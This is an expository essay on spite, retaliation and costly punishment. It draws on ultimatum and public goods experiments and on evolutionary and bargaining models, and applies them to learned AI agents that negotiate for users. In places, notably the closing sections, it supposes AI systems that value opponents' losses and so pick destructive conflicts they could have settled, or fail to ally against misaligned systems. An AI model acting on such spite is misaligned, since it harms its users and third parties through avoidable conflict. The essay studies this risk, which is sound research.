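# Spite, retaliation and costly punishment in learned AI agents

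## The games and the dispositions they measure

Costly punishment means giving up some of one's own payoff to reduce someone else's. In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, offers a split of a sum, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects the split, both get nothing. A responder who turns down 2 units out of 10 is therefore engaging in costly punishment, since the responder loses 2 units and the proposer loses 8. People in laboratory experiments regularly refuse such offers from strangers they will never meet again, and experimental economists have argued about the reasons since the early 1980s.

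The same behaviour matters for learned agents, AI systems whose behaviour comes from training on data or reward rather than from hand-written rules. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton worry that an AI system which values other agents' losses will fight when it could have settled. They also acknowledge a possible drawback of removing this trait: rivals might offer worse deals to a system they believe to be less spiteful, though they expect this effect to be small. Depending on which concern one stresses, a readiness to punish looks like protection against exploitation or a source of needless and destructive conflict. Making progress on that disagreement requires knowing what an agent wants when it refuses or punishes, and a refusal alone is weak evidence of that.

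### Why a payoff-maximizer takes the 2 units

Game theorists solve the ultimatum game by backward induction, which starts from the last move and works back. The responder moves last. If she cares only about her own money, she accepts an offer of 2 units because rejecting it would leave her with 0. For the same reason, she would accept any offer above zero. A proposer who knows this offers the smallest possible amount and keeps the rest. These two plans form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which means that each player's plan is a best reply to the other's at every point in the game, including points that play never reaches.

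The condition about unreached points rules out threats that the responder would not carry out. Suppose she plans to reject anything below 5. A proposer who expects this offers 5, she accepts, and neither could gain by switching plans alone. This pair of plans is therefore a Nash equilibrium, which is a weaker requirement than subgame perfection. Güth and Kocher (2013) point out in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* that Nash equilibria can support every possible division of the sum. Subgame perfection excludes nearly all of them, because a payoff-maximizer would accept an offer of 2 if she actually received one, and a proposer who knows this has no reason to believe her threat. A responder who really would refuse gets the 5, provided the proposer knows she would.

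Someone who refuses 2 of 10, with no later rounds in which to profit from it, is therefore maximizing something other than money. That doesn't make her irrational, and Güth and Kocher take rejections to refute only "material opportunism", the assumption that people maximize their own payoff in every situation, not rationality in a broader sense. Concern for the common good might explain why people pay into a shared pool, but it doesn't explain a rejection, because a rejection leaves both players with nothing.

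Some economists used learning models to defend the assumption that responders maximize money. As Fehr and Schmidt (2006) explain in *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism*, refusing a small offer costs the responder little, so she learns only slowly to accept it, while the proposer loses a lot and quickly learns to offer more. In simulations, play often took thousands of rounds to come near the textbook prediction. Fehr and Schmidt find it hard to believe that people make systematic mistakes in so simple a decision, and they seem right, since people can see without practice that 2 is more than 0. Another explanation, which is harder to dismiss, is that people mostly deal with others repeatedly, where refusing bad terms benefits them, and may carry the habit into a one-off game where it doesn't. Fehr and Schmidt call this argument half right, since norms from daily life clearly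 shape play in the laboratory.

### How people play

*An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) reports the first ultimatum experiment, which used sums between 4 and 10 German marks. According to Falk, in *Experimental and behavioral economics*, 7 of 21 proposers offered half, and the mean offer was 37 percent of the sum. A week later, with experienced players, only 2 of 21 offered half, the mean fell to 32 percent, and responders rejected 5 of the 21 offers.

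Hundreds of experiments followed. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40 percent of the sum on average and responders rejected 16 percent of offers. This average understates how often responders reject low offers, because most offers are generous. For offers below 20 percent of the sum, Fehr and Schmidt put the probability of rejection at 0.4 to 0.6, while Güth and Kocher describe acceptance falling quickly towards zero. Either way, a low offer has a poor expected payoff, and proposers seem to know it, since the average gift is only 10 to 25 percent in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse.

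Rejection rates also depend on how the experimenter elicits the decision. In some experiments, the responder sees an offer and then decides. Others use the strategy method, in which she states in advance the lowest share she will accept. A payoff-maximizer would behave the same way under both, but in the 2003 working-paper version of the pooled analysis, the strategy method raised the rejection rate by about 13 percentage points. So a threshold that someone states in advance isn't interchangeable with one that an observer infers from refusals.

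Raising the stakes lowers the rejection rate, slowly at first. The same working paper estimates that making the sum 48 percent larger affects responders about as much as offering them one more percentage point of it. In an experiment in Indonesia where players could earn three months' income, rejections became only slightly rarer, but in a later experiment in India, with up to 40 weeks' wages at stake, they fell close to zero. Offers and rejections also differ a good deal between societies. Across 15 small-scale societies that Fehr and Schmidt review, mean offers ran from 26 percent among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 percent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, many responders rejected offers of more than half, apparently because accepting a large gift there puts the receiver in the giver's debt.

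Players do not always treat an equal split as the standard. Güth and Kocher recount that when Güth and Tietz auctioned off the roles of proposer and responder, hardly anyone divided the sum equally, and offers settled around a third. Proposers had paid about twice as much for their role as responders had, and both sides apparently took that into account.

### Two games with a price on punishment

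In the ultimatum game, the offer fixes both how much the responder gives up to punish and how much the proposer loses. A responder who refuses 2 out of 10 always gives up 2 and destroys 8 of the proposer's payoff. Two other games let the punisher choose how much to give up.

In a public goods game, group members choose how much to contribute to a pool, which the experimenter multiplies and shares equally among them. A common version has four players with 20 tokens each, and every token in the pool returns 0.4 tokens to each player. A player who contributes a token therefore loses 0.6 tokens, while the group as a whole gains 0.6. If all four contribute everything, each ends with 32 tokens. If one player keeps all 20 while the others contribute everything, that player ends with 44 and the others end with 24 each.

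In the punishment stage that follows, players see what everyone contributed and can pay to reduce each other's payoffs, typically spending 1 token for every 3 that the target loses. If the three contributors spend 2 tokens each, they end with 22 each, while the free rider loses 18 and ends with 26, less than the 32 he would have had by contributing. If the game ends there, a payoff-maximizer would never spend those 2 tokens, because she gains nothing from it, and a group of payoff-maximizers who expect this would contribute nothing to the pool either. But human groups with a punishment stage often sustain contributions. Players can also punish those who contributed as much as they did or more (antisocial punishment) and, if the game has a further stage, punish whoever punished them (counter-punishment).

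The third-party punishment game gives the decision to punish to a bystander. Player A has 100 tokens and can pass any number of them to player B, who has none and makes no choice. Player C has 50 tokens, watches, and can spend them to reduce A's total, again removing 3 for each 1 spent. C has suffered no harm and gains nothing by spending. In an experiment by Fehr and Fischbacher, reported by Fehr and Schmidt, players A who passed 50 or more tokens were rarely punished. When A passed fewer than 50, roughly 60 percent of players C punished, and they punished harder the less A gave.

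An A who gave nothing lost 42 tokens on average, which left him with 58. He would have kept only 50 after an equal split, so giving nothing was still profitable when one bystander could punish him. It became unprofitable when C was also the recipient in a separate pair, and presumably found it easier to sympathize with B. Victims who could punish for themselves also punished more heavily than bystanders did.

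### Five motives for one refusal

At least five motives could lead a responder to refuse 2 of 10.

She may have inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes that is usually stronger when one is behind than when one is ahead. If it is strong enough, she would rather both players get nothing than get 2 herself while the other gets 8.

The responder may be reacting to what the proposer meant by the offer. The economist Matthew Rabin built a model on this idea in 1993, in which people want to be nice to those who treat them fairly and to punish those who hurt them. Equality still matters, because players judge how kind or hostile an intention was by the division the action produces. The model is harder to work with than one about outcomes, because a player's payoff depends on beliefs about why the other player acted.

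The responder in an ultimatum game may want the proposer to lose. Spite is valuing another agent's loss for its own sake, at least under some conditions, and Macé and colleagues distinguish kinds of spite by those conditions. Generalized spite applies to any other agent, while vengefulness needs a trigger, either a perceived wrong or a broken norm. They also include spite towards particular groups, which an ultimatum game between anonymous strangers doesn't bring out. Economists often use the word more narrowly. Fehr and Schmidt reserve "spiteful" for someone who values others' payoffs negatively regardless of the distribution or how the others behaved, which is generalized spite.

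The responder may instead be teaching the proposer a lesson. Instrumental punishment is punishment chosen only for its effect on future behaviour, so it makes sense only when there is future behaviour to influence. Retaliation means harming an agent in response to its harmful or uncooperative act, whatever the motive.

If the two players will meet again, any of the five motives can produce the refusal. Other situations distinguish between the motives. The table shows the choice expected from an agent with only one motive, strong enough that the agent will give up the payoff needed to act on it.

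| Motive | Refuses 2 of 10 in a one-off game | Refuses 2 of 10 when a lottery set the split | Pays to harm someone poorer who did nothing wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion | yes | yes | no |
| Response to intentions | yes | no | no |
| Generalized spite | yes | yes | yes |
| Vengefulness | yes | no | no |
| Instrumental punishment | no | no | no |

Response to intentions and vengefulness predict the same behavior throughout, because the hostile half of Rabin's model is, by the definitions above, a form of vengefulness. Rabin's model also has a friendly half, in which an agent gives up some of its own payoff to reward a generous proposer. A merely vengeful agent has no reason to do this, so a study that uses only stingy offers will not detect the difference.

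### Two formulas for one threshold

A responder's rejection threshold is the smallest share of the sum she accepts. It is a convenient summary of her behavior, and two of the motives give simple formulas for it.

Start with inequity aversion, in the version that Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), proposed. A player with payoff x, facing someone with payoff y, has the utility

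U = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0)

Here α is the weight on being behind and β the weight on being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α and lies between 0 and 1. Let the sum be 1 and the offer s be less than half. If the responder accepts, she has s, the proposer has 1 − s, and she is behind by 1 − 2s, so her utility is s − α(1 − 2s). If she rejects, both have nothing and her utility is 0. She accepts when s − α(1 − 2s) ≥ 0, which rearranges to

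s ≥ α/(1 + 2α)

With α = 1/3 the threshold is 0.2, and with α = 0.75 it is 0.3. It never exceeds one half, however large α is. At an equal split there is no inequality to give her a reason to reject. Above an equal split she is ahead, and because β is below 1, she won't destroy her own larger share to remove the inequality.

Now take a responder with generalized spite. Her spite weight σ is how much of her own payoff she would give up to take one unit from the other player, so her utility is x − σy. Accepting is worth s − σ(1 − s) to her and rejecting is worth 0. She accepts when

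s ≥ σ/(1 + σ)

A σ of 1/4 gives a threshold of 0.2, and a σ of 3/7, about 0.43, gives 0.3.

Suppose a responder refuses every offer below 0.3 and accepts every offer from 0.3 up. This behavior fits either an aversion to being behind, with α = 0.75, or spite, with σ = 0.43. Collecting more offers below one half will not distinguish the two, because they predict the same choices whenever the player is behind. In that case, the Fehr-Schmidt utility is (1 + α)x − αy. Dividing by 1 + α changes no choice and gives x − [α/(1 + α)]y, which is the spite formula with σ = α/(1 + α).

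Inequity aversion and spite can lead to different choices when the agent is ahead. Suppose an agent has 10 units, another player has 6, and the agent can give up 1 unit to destroy 3 of the other player's. An inequity-averse agent refuses at any α, because it would lose a unit and widen the gap from 4 to 6. A spiteful agent with σ = 0.43 accepts, because it values the other player's loss at about 1.29 units. An agent with σ = 0.25 would accept only if each unit it gave up destroyed more than 4. A spiteful agent rejects an equal split only if its σ is above 1, so equal splits identify only extreme cases.

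The third-party game offers some human evidence. An A who passed on exactly 50 tokens ended level with C, at 50 each. Each token C spent took 3 from A, so any C with generalized spite and a σ above 1/3 would still have bought deductions, but the Cs rarely did. Strong generalized spite therefore looks uncommon among those players, which fits the judgement of Macé and colleagues that a preference for unconditionally imposing large costs on others is rare in humans while vengefulness is ubiquitous. The game can miss weaker spite, since a C with a σ of 1/4 would have bought no deductions but would still reject any offer under 20 percent in an ultimatum game. It also can't separate dislike of inequality from anger at a stingy A, because A was ahead of C exactly when A had given less than half.

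Vengefulness makes the threshold even harder to interpret, because the threshold shows which offers a responder will punish but very little about how much she would give up to punish them. Suppose a responder regards any offer under 0.3 as a wrong and, once wronged, has a σ of 5. She refuses everything below 0.3 and accepts everything else, as does the mildly inequity-averse responder with α = 0.75. The ultimatum game can't distinguish the two, since refusing is the most either can do. In a game that sets how much a responder must give up for each unit she takes from the proposer, the vengeful responder would give up 5 units to take 1, while the other would give up less than half a unit.

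Acceptance can also be misleading. Fehr and Schmidt discuss an experiment in which several responders faced a single proposer, and the deal went through if any of them accepted. By the fifth and last round, 71 percent of the responders had set the minimum offer they would accept at zero, and the average minimum was below 5 percent of the sum. These responders may have cared about fairness as much as people who refuse an offer of 2 out of 10. A responder who expects someone else to accept cannot equalize the outcome or hurt the proposer by refusing, so neither inequity aversion nor spite gives her a reason to refuse. She might well refuse the same offer if she were the only responder.

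## The case that a readiness to punish protects fair dealing

Inequity aversion, anger and spite can all lead a responder to reject offers below the same threshold. A proposer who knows that threshold has a reason to meet it, whatever the responder's motive. The case for agents that punish at a loss therefore starts with the claim that others treat them better because they would punish bad treatment.

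### A threat that a maximizer cannot make

Suppose two players have 10 units to split, in whole units, and the proposer knows that the responder rejects anything below 4. He offers 4 and keeps 6, because a lower offer would leave him with nothing and a higher one would leave him with less than 6. If he knows instead that the responder maximizes her own payoff, he offers 1 and keeps 9. The responder with the threshold earns 3 units more than the maximizer without having to reject an offer, but her threshold would leave her worse off if proposers didn't know about it.

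The maximizer can't get the same result by announcing that she will refuse anything below 4, because the proposer knows she would back down. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to back down. In one of his examples, a buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than a certain price. Paying more would then also lose him the bet, so the seller has to take his limit seriously.

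Few people arrange such bets before they bargain. Two other economists, Jack Hirshleifer in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987) and Robert Frank in *Passions within Reason* (1988), argued that emotions can also make a threat credible. A responder who gets angry enough at an offer of 1 will want to refuse it, so her threat is credible even though refusing loses her money. Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, describe how this theory grew out of the game theory of threats and promises before evolutionary biologists and psychologists took it up.

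The argument works only if others can see the anger. *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* reports an ultimatum experiment in which proposers read a written threat from the responder while watching a film clip of an angry or a neutral face. Some threats demanded an equal split, which a proposer would find believable anyway, and others demanded 70 percent of the money. The angry face raised offers when the demand was 70 percent but made no difference when it was half. This roughly fits Frank's argument, because a display of anger should add little to a threat people already believe.

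Psychologists still dispute whether anger makes people refuse unfair offers. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* compares the view that anger overrides self-interest with the view that people prefer fairer outcomes or want bad behaviour punished, and favours the second. The answer makes little difference to the responder's bargaining position, because a stable preference for refusing an offer of 1 out of 10 deters that offer as well as a temper does, provided the proposer can detect it.

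A more serious gap is that nothing so far singles out a fair threshold. By the previous section's formulas, a threshold of 4 out of 10 corresponds to an inequity aversion of α = 2 or a spite weight of σ = 2/3. A responder with a σ of 9 has a threshold of 9, so a proposer who knows this offers her 9 and keeps 1. Commitment protects whatever share the responder insists on, but it doesn't explain why she would insist on about half.

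### When past acceptances become known

Evolutionary models address both this gap and the question of how such a disposition could survive, given that refusing loses money. Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000), in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, begin with a small version of the game that has only two possible offers, one low and one high, both below half. Take 0.1 and 0.4 of the sum as an example. Three types of player matter:

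- The reasonable type offers 0.1 and accepts anything.
- The fair type offers 0.4 and rejects 0.1.
- A third type, which one might call lenient, offers 0.4 but accepts anything.

Players meet at random and play each role equally often. Types that earn more than average become more common, either because people imitate them or because they leave more offspring.

The table gives the payoff to each row's type from playing one game as proposer and one as responder. The first number applies when proposers know nothing about the responder. The second applies when a high offerer sometimes learns that the responder would accept less, and so offers her 0.3 on average instead of 0.4.

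| Type | Meets reasonable | Meets lenient | Meets fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.3 / 1.2 | 0.4 / 0.3 |
| Lenient | 0.7 / 0.8 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 0.9 |
| Fair | 0.6 / 0.7 | 1.0 / 1.1 | 1.0 / 1.0 |

Without information, low offers can take over a population of fair players, because nothing rewards those players for being willing to refuse. A reasonable player who enters the population at first earns 0.4 while everyone else earns 1.0. But lenient players earn as much as fair ones while everybody makes high offers, so their numbers can drift upwards by chance. When a few low offerers appear, lenient players do slightly better than fair ones because they take the 0.1 that fair players refuse. Once lenient players make up more than two-thirds of the population, a reasonable player earns more than anyone else, and low offers take over.

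Information supplies that reward. In the second set of numbers, a fair player earns 0.1 more than a lenient one from every meeting with a high offerer, because high offerers never try to give her less. This advantage stops the drift, and would do so even if the average reduction were tiny. The population then ends up entirely reasonable or entirely fair, depending on where it starts. With these numbers and only those two types present, the reasonable type wins only if it starts as more than 70 percent of the population. When Nowak and colleagues add random disturbances such as mutation, the fair type wins in the long run.

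The full model lets offers and thresholds take any value between 0 and 1. In each generation, 100 players each play about 50 rounds in each role, leave offspring in proportion to their earnings, and pass on their offer and threshold with small random changes. A proposer offers his usual amount or the lowest amount he knows the responder has accepted, whichever is smaller. One time in ten, he tries a slightly lower offer. Some fraction of the players learn of each accepted deal. When that fraction is zero, offers and thresholds both fall close to zero. As it rises, both approach one half, with the threshold slightly below the offer. Refusing a low offer can benefit a responder even if he never meets the same proposer again, because it keeps other proposers from learning that he would accept so little.

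The result of one half depends partly on Nowak and colleagues' decision to allow only strategies in which a player's threshold is no higher than the share she keeps for herself when she proposes. They justify this by supposing that players don't regard proposing as the worse role. Without the restriction, abundant information pushes offers towards the whole sum, because a responder whose threshold everyone knows in effect makes the offer. So the model explains well why a willingness to refuse survives, but less well why offers settle at an equal split.

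### Fair offers as a defence against spite

In that model, refusing earns a player a reputation. Forber and Smead (2014), in *The evolution of fairness through spite*, remove reputation and ask what happens when players who refuse simply do better *relative to* those whose payoff they destroy. Proposers offer either half or an unfair share, which is 0.1 in most of their calculations. Responders either accept every offer or reject unfair ones. This gives four types: the three familiar ones and a spiteful type that makes unfair offers and rejects them. The population is very large, and players take each role equally often.

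If players meet at random, spite dies out. About 71 percent of simulated populations end up making and accepting unfair offers, and the remaining 29 percent become mixtures in which everyone offers half. Forber and Smead then introduce negative assortment, meaning that players meet types other than their own more often than they would by chance. With probability r, a player meets someone of a different type, and otherwise meets anyone at random.

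Under negative assortment, players usually meet competing types, so harming the other player can help one's own type. Spite spreads when r exceeds the spiteful player's loss divided by the victim's loss. If a responder rejects an offer of 0.1, the responder loses 0.1 and the proposer loses 0.9, so spite spreads when r exceeds 1/9. If the responder rejects an equal split, each loses 0.5, so spite would spread only if r exceeded 1, which is impossible. A spiteful responder therefore cannot gain an advantage over a proposer who offers half.

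In 10,000 simulations, raising r from 0 to 0.15 eliminated the populations in which everyone made and accepted unfair offers. Fair offers rose from 29 to 61 percent of all offers, then fell to 44 percent as r increased to 0.30. When Forber and Smead also let a small share of offspring change type at random, the populations in which everyone offered half were no longer stable, and only spite could keep a substantial proportion of offers fair.

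At an r of 0.15, nearly three-quarters of these populations ended as a mix of spiteful players and lenient players, who offer half and accept any offer. The reported averages imply that more than half of the players in such a mix were spiteful. When a spiteful player meets a lenient one, the spiteful player earns 1.4 over the two roles and the lenient player earns 0.6. Two spiteful players earn nothing when they meet. Spite makes generosity a better strategy than greed here, but lenient players still do badly in most encounters, and spiteful players do not deal fairly themselves.

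The assortment is also hard to produce. Small populations create some, because nobody plays against herself, but Forber and Smead put the effect at 1/(N − 1) in a population of N, which exceeds 1/9 only when there are fewer than ten players. Groups that seek out rivals, or treat outsiders differently from members, might produce more. The model is best read as showing that spite *can* sustain fair offers under a particular pattern of encounters, whereas the mechanism in Nowak and colleagues requires only that players' reputations spread.

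### Contributions under threat

*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) reports an experiment in which 112 students in Zurich played the public goods game for real money. They played the same four-player version as in the earlier example, and each received 20 new tokens per period. Everyone played ten periods with a punishment stage and ten without. Each punishment point took away 10 percent of the target's earnings for that period. The first point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30 in total.

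Some groups stayed together for all ten periods. In other sessions, the experimenters reshuffled the players into new groups every period, so a punisher had almost no chance of benefiting if the target later behaved better. Even in the groups that stayed together, players couldn't track one another because the computer listed the other members' contributions in random order. The table shows average contributions out of 20.

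| Groups | All periods, no punishment | All periods, punishment | Last period, no punishment | Last period, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Stable | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

The last period is the most telling because nobody could gain by punishing in it. Even then, 82.5 percent of the players in stable groups contributed all 20 tokens when others could punish, while 53 percent of the same players contributed nothing when others couldn't. Contributions also jumped as soon as the punishment stage was introduced, before anyone in those sessions had used it. The players evidently expected some others to punish at a loss, which is the kind of credible threat that Hirshleifer and Frank had in mind. Fehr and Gächter draw this link themselves in the longer working-paper version (1999), and report that free riding made contributors angry, and angrier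 the further the free rider's contribution fell below the group's.

The punishers also mostly targeted low contributors. The further a player's contribution fell below the average of the others, the more punishment points he received, while contributing more than the average didn't systematically increase his punishment. In stable groups, 89 percent of the players punished after keeping some of their tokens gave more in the next period, by 4.6 tokens on average.

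*Unobserved punishment supports cooperation* reports an experiment that withheld the results of punishment until later, so that punishing could not influence anyone in the meantime. People punished slightly more under this condition, though they should have punished less if their only aim was to encourage good behaviour that would spread and eventually benefit them. This supports the commitment argument in particular, because a disposition to punish that vanished whenever punishment stopped benefiting the punisher would deter nobody in a last round.

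Higher contributions don't necessarily make a group richer, because punishment lowers the payoffs of both the punisher and the punished. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, groups with a punishment stage at first earned less than groups without one. Groups that kept the same members earned more with punishment from the fourth period on, and about 20 percent more in the last period. Groups whose members were reshuffled earned more only in the last two periods, finishing with a 10 percent gain. Engelmann and Nikiforakis count this experiment and Fehr and Gächter's 2002 experiment among several in which the option to punish often lowered group earnings overall.

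The trend within these experiments suggested that ten periods were too few, so Gächter, Renner and Sefton kept groups together for 50 periods in *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (2008). The groups that could punish contributed more and earned more. Bryner's *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests* reports that the players earned more because they rarely needed to punish once free riders knew that punishers were around. Gächter said that "punishment just works as a threat." National Geographic's *Why punishment is worth it in the end* adds that the arrangement weakened in the final round, when some players tried free riding and others punished with impunity.

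So in a stable group with a long future, the benefits of a willingness to punish can outweigh the losses. This is the best evidence that the threat benefits the whole group and not just the person who makes it. But Engelmann and Nikiforakis point out that the design restricted players' punishment strategies, and a group whose members can counter-punish may fare worse.

### Two objections from the critics of strong reciprocity

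Fehr and Henrich define strong reciprocity as a tendency to repay gifts and to punish people who break norms of cooperation and fairness, even in anonymous, one-time encounters with strangers. They argue that a substantial fraction of people have this tendency. Critics dispute this claim on two grounds.

The philosopher Francesco Guala and the cognitive scientist Nicolas Baumard argue that people rarely punish in this way outside the laboratory. They think people mostly avoid cheats or complain about them to others, which requires little sacrifice. Binmore (2006), a game theorist, accepts that most people will make small sacrifices for others and a few will make large ones, but he sees no real support for the bigger conclusions some of his colleagues draw.

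Fehr and Gächter's own examples from outside the laboratory support their critics about as well as they support strong reciprocity. During the British miners' strike of 1984, mining communities expelled strike-breakers from football teams, bands and choirs. This must have hurt the strike-breakers a good deal, but each of the remaining members gave up almost nothing. The 1979 oil crisis provides a better example of strong reciprocity. American motorists fought with strangers who had pushed into petrol queues, and one motorist shot another dead. Those punishers took a large risk for no future gain, though a few angry drivers don't show how common the behaviour is.

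Punishment may be rare because the threat of it works and so seldom has to be carried out, as defenders can argue. It would also be rare if hardly anyone were willing to punish and people behaved decently for other reasons. To distinguish these explanations, we would need to know how often people punish open cheating when doing so requires a large sacrifice, and anecdotes can't settle that. Laboratory results show that people will punish when an experimenter gives them a cheap and safe way to do it, but they are much weaker evidence that this kind of punishment sustains most cooperation in daily life.

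The other objection is that people who reject low ultimatum offers may not be upholding a norm of fairness. Yamagishi and colleagues (2012) argued this because the same people were no more cooperative than others in other games. Later studies give this some support. Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014), in *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, ran two large experiments in which responders also played the dictator game. The people who punished low offers fell into two groups, those who shared fairly when they could have kept everything and those who did not, whom the study calls spiteful. Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues (2016), in *Is costly punishment altruistic?*, found that adults who had shown extraordinary altruism in real life refused unfair offers no more often than a comparison group.

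These findings seriously weaken strong reciprocity as an explanation of why people refuse. They do less damage to the commitment argument, which requires only that others know the offer below which a responder will refuse. A selfish responder who resents being treated as easy to exploit gets the 4 units just as surely as a fair-minded one. But the findings limit what the argument establishes. A readiness to refuse protects the responder's own share, and she may be quite willing to give others nothing when it's her turn. The broader claim that punishers protect fair dealing for everyone has to rest on the public goods experiments, where they punished people who took advantage of the whole group.

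### Agents that bargain for someone else

None of these models or experiments involved AI agents, so applying them to AI systems is an inference, but the basic calculation carries over easily. Suppose a buyer values an item at 60, the seller would accept as little as 50, and the buyer's AI agent negotiates in whole units. If the agent accepts any price that leaves the buyer better off, a seller who knows this asks for 59, the worst price the buyer would accept. If the agent refuses to pay more than 56 and the seller knows that, the seller asks for 56 and still gains 6.

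Sellers might also find it easier to learn an AI agent's threshold than a person's. Many copies of the same model can bargain for different users at once, and if they all behave alike, a seller who sees one copy accept a low offer learns what the others would accept. This would correspond to the case in the simulations by Nowak and colleagues where a large fraction of proposers know about each accepted deal. A copy that accepts any offer would then lower the offers made to every user of that model, and a copy that holds out would help to raise them.

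The same arrangement gives each user less reason to want an agent that refuses poor offers. When a copy refuses one, its own user loses the deal, while most of the benefit goes to other users whose copies receive better offers later. A user who cares only about today's purchase would prefer an agent that quietly accepts the poor offer and relies on the reputation the other copies have earned. The lenient players in the evolutionary model gained in the same way as long as nobody could tell them apart from the fair ones.

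## The case that spite makes conflict likelier and more destructive

When the buyer's agent in the last example refuses a price, the sale falls through and neither side loses anything it already had. But countries that can't agree on a border may go to war, and a union that rejects a pay offer may strike. Hirshleifer, in *Theorizing about conflict*, groups war, crime, lawsuits and strikes together, and argues that preferences, opportunities and perceptions determine whether people fight or settle. Spite is a preference for an opponent's losses, so a spiteful agent has more reason to fight.

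Macé and colleagues describe two ways spite makes conflict more likely and more destructive. A fight usually destroys resources on both sides, and a spiteful agent treats its opponent's losses as partial compensation for its own. If its spite weight σ is 0.5, a fight that destroys 0.1 units on each side counts as a loss of only 0.05. The agent also values winning more, because it cares about depriving its opponent of a share as well as getting one itself.

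They add that spite does not by definition raise the expected costs of conflict. Those costs depend on how often agents fight as well as how much each fight destroys, and an opponent who knows that an agent is spiteful may offer it better terms to avoid a fight. An argument that spite raises the expected costs therefore has to account for how it affects bargaining.

### How spite shrinks the bargaining range

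The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. It treats a fight as a failed bargain, as economists and political scientists often do. Agents A and B have 1 unit to divide. If they fight, A wins the whole unit with probability p, and fighting reduces A's payoff by c_A and B's by c_B, whoever wins. On average, A ends up with p − c_A and B with 1 − p − c_B. Each agent's utility is its own payoff minus σ times the other's.

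A settlement that gives A a share x is worth x − σ_A(1 − x) to A. A fight is worth (p − c_A) − σ_A(1 − p − c_B). A accepts the settlement when it is worth at least as much as the fight, which rearranges to

x ≥ p − (c_A − σ_A c_B)/(1 + σ_A)

By symmetry, the smallest share B accepts is (1 − p) − (c_B − σ_B c_A)/(1 + σ_B). The bargaining range, the set of settlements both sides prefer to fighting, runs from A's minimum to 1 minus B's minimum.

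Both effects that Macé and colleagues describe appear in A's minimum. The term σ_A c_B is the credit A gives itself for B's costs. The denominator, 1 + σ_A, reflects the higher stakes. Each extra bit of the prize is worth more to a spiteful agent, so its own costs of fighting matter less by comparison. The table uses p = 0.5 and costs of 0.1 for each side.

| | A's minimum | Most that B will let A have | Width of the range |
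|---|---|---|---|
| No spite | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| A has σ = 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Both have σ = 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.07 |

A's spite raises A's minimum from 0.40 to about 0.47. If B knows this and makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, A gets 0.47 without fighting, which is the commitment advantage from the previous section. But the same term in the formula removes a third of the range, so an agent can't get the better terms without leaving less room for agreement. If B is equally spiteful, the range shrinks to a third of its original size, and settling in the middle gives each agent 0.50, the same as without spite.

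Adding the two sides together gives the width of the range:

(c_A + c_B)(1 − σ_A σ_B)/((1 + σ_A)(1 + σ_B))

If only A is spiteful, the range narrows as σ_A grows but never closes, unless a fight would leave B with a negative payoff. In that case, a sufficiently spiteful A prefers fighting even to taking the whole unit. If both are spiteful, the range closes when σ_A σ_B reaches 1, for example when each agent values the other's loss as much as its own gain.

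A vengeful agent can narrow the range in the middle of a negotiation. Suppose A has no spite until it perceives a wrong, and B opens by offering 0.42, which is inside the range of 0.40 to 0.60. If A treats the offer as an insult and its σ jumps to 0.5, A's minimum rises to 0.47 and it would now rather fight than accept 0.42. B can avoid this by offering 0.47 from the start, provided B knows what A considers insulting.

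The same problem can affect ordinary trade and alliances. *On Trade in Bilateral Oligopolies with Altruistic and Spiteful Agents* (2018) studies markets with only a few traders on each side. It gives examples in which spite leaves no trade equilibrium even though the gains from trade are high. Macé and colleagues worry that spite could keep aligned AI systems, those that pursue what their developers intend, from forming alliances that would deter misaligned ones.

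### Why a narrow range matters when agents are uncertain

If both sides know each other's minimum, a range of 0.07 is enough, because both prefer any settlement inside it to a fight. But real bargainers have to guess each other's minimum, and Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, explains how guessing leads to fights between agents who would both have preferred a settlement. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical AI system with abilities as broad as a person's.) A bargainer who demands more gets more if the other side gives in, but the other side is more likely to refuse.

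Suppose B makes a single offer. B has no spite and gets 0.40 on average from a fight. It doesn't know whether A is a payoff-maximizer, who accepts 0.40, or has a σ of 0.5 and refuses anything under 0.47. Either type accepts 0.47, which leaves B with 0.53. Offering 0.40 leaves B with 0.60 if A maximizes its payoff, but leads to a fight if A is spiteful. The low offer is better for B on average whenever B puts the chance that A is spiteful below one in three. If B puts it at one in four, it will make the low offer, and if that estimate is right, an avoidable fight will follow a quarter of the time.

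If B also has a σ of 0.5, it makes the low offer whenever it puts the chance of refusal below one in two. The low offer still saves B 0.07, but B has less to lose from a refusal, because it would now concede at most 0.53 to A to avoid a fight, compared with 0.60 without spite. Narrowing the range therefore makes bargainers more willing to risk a refusal, as well as leaving them less room for honest mistakes.

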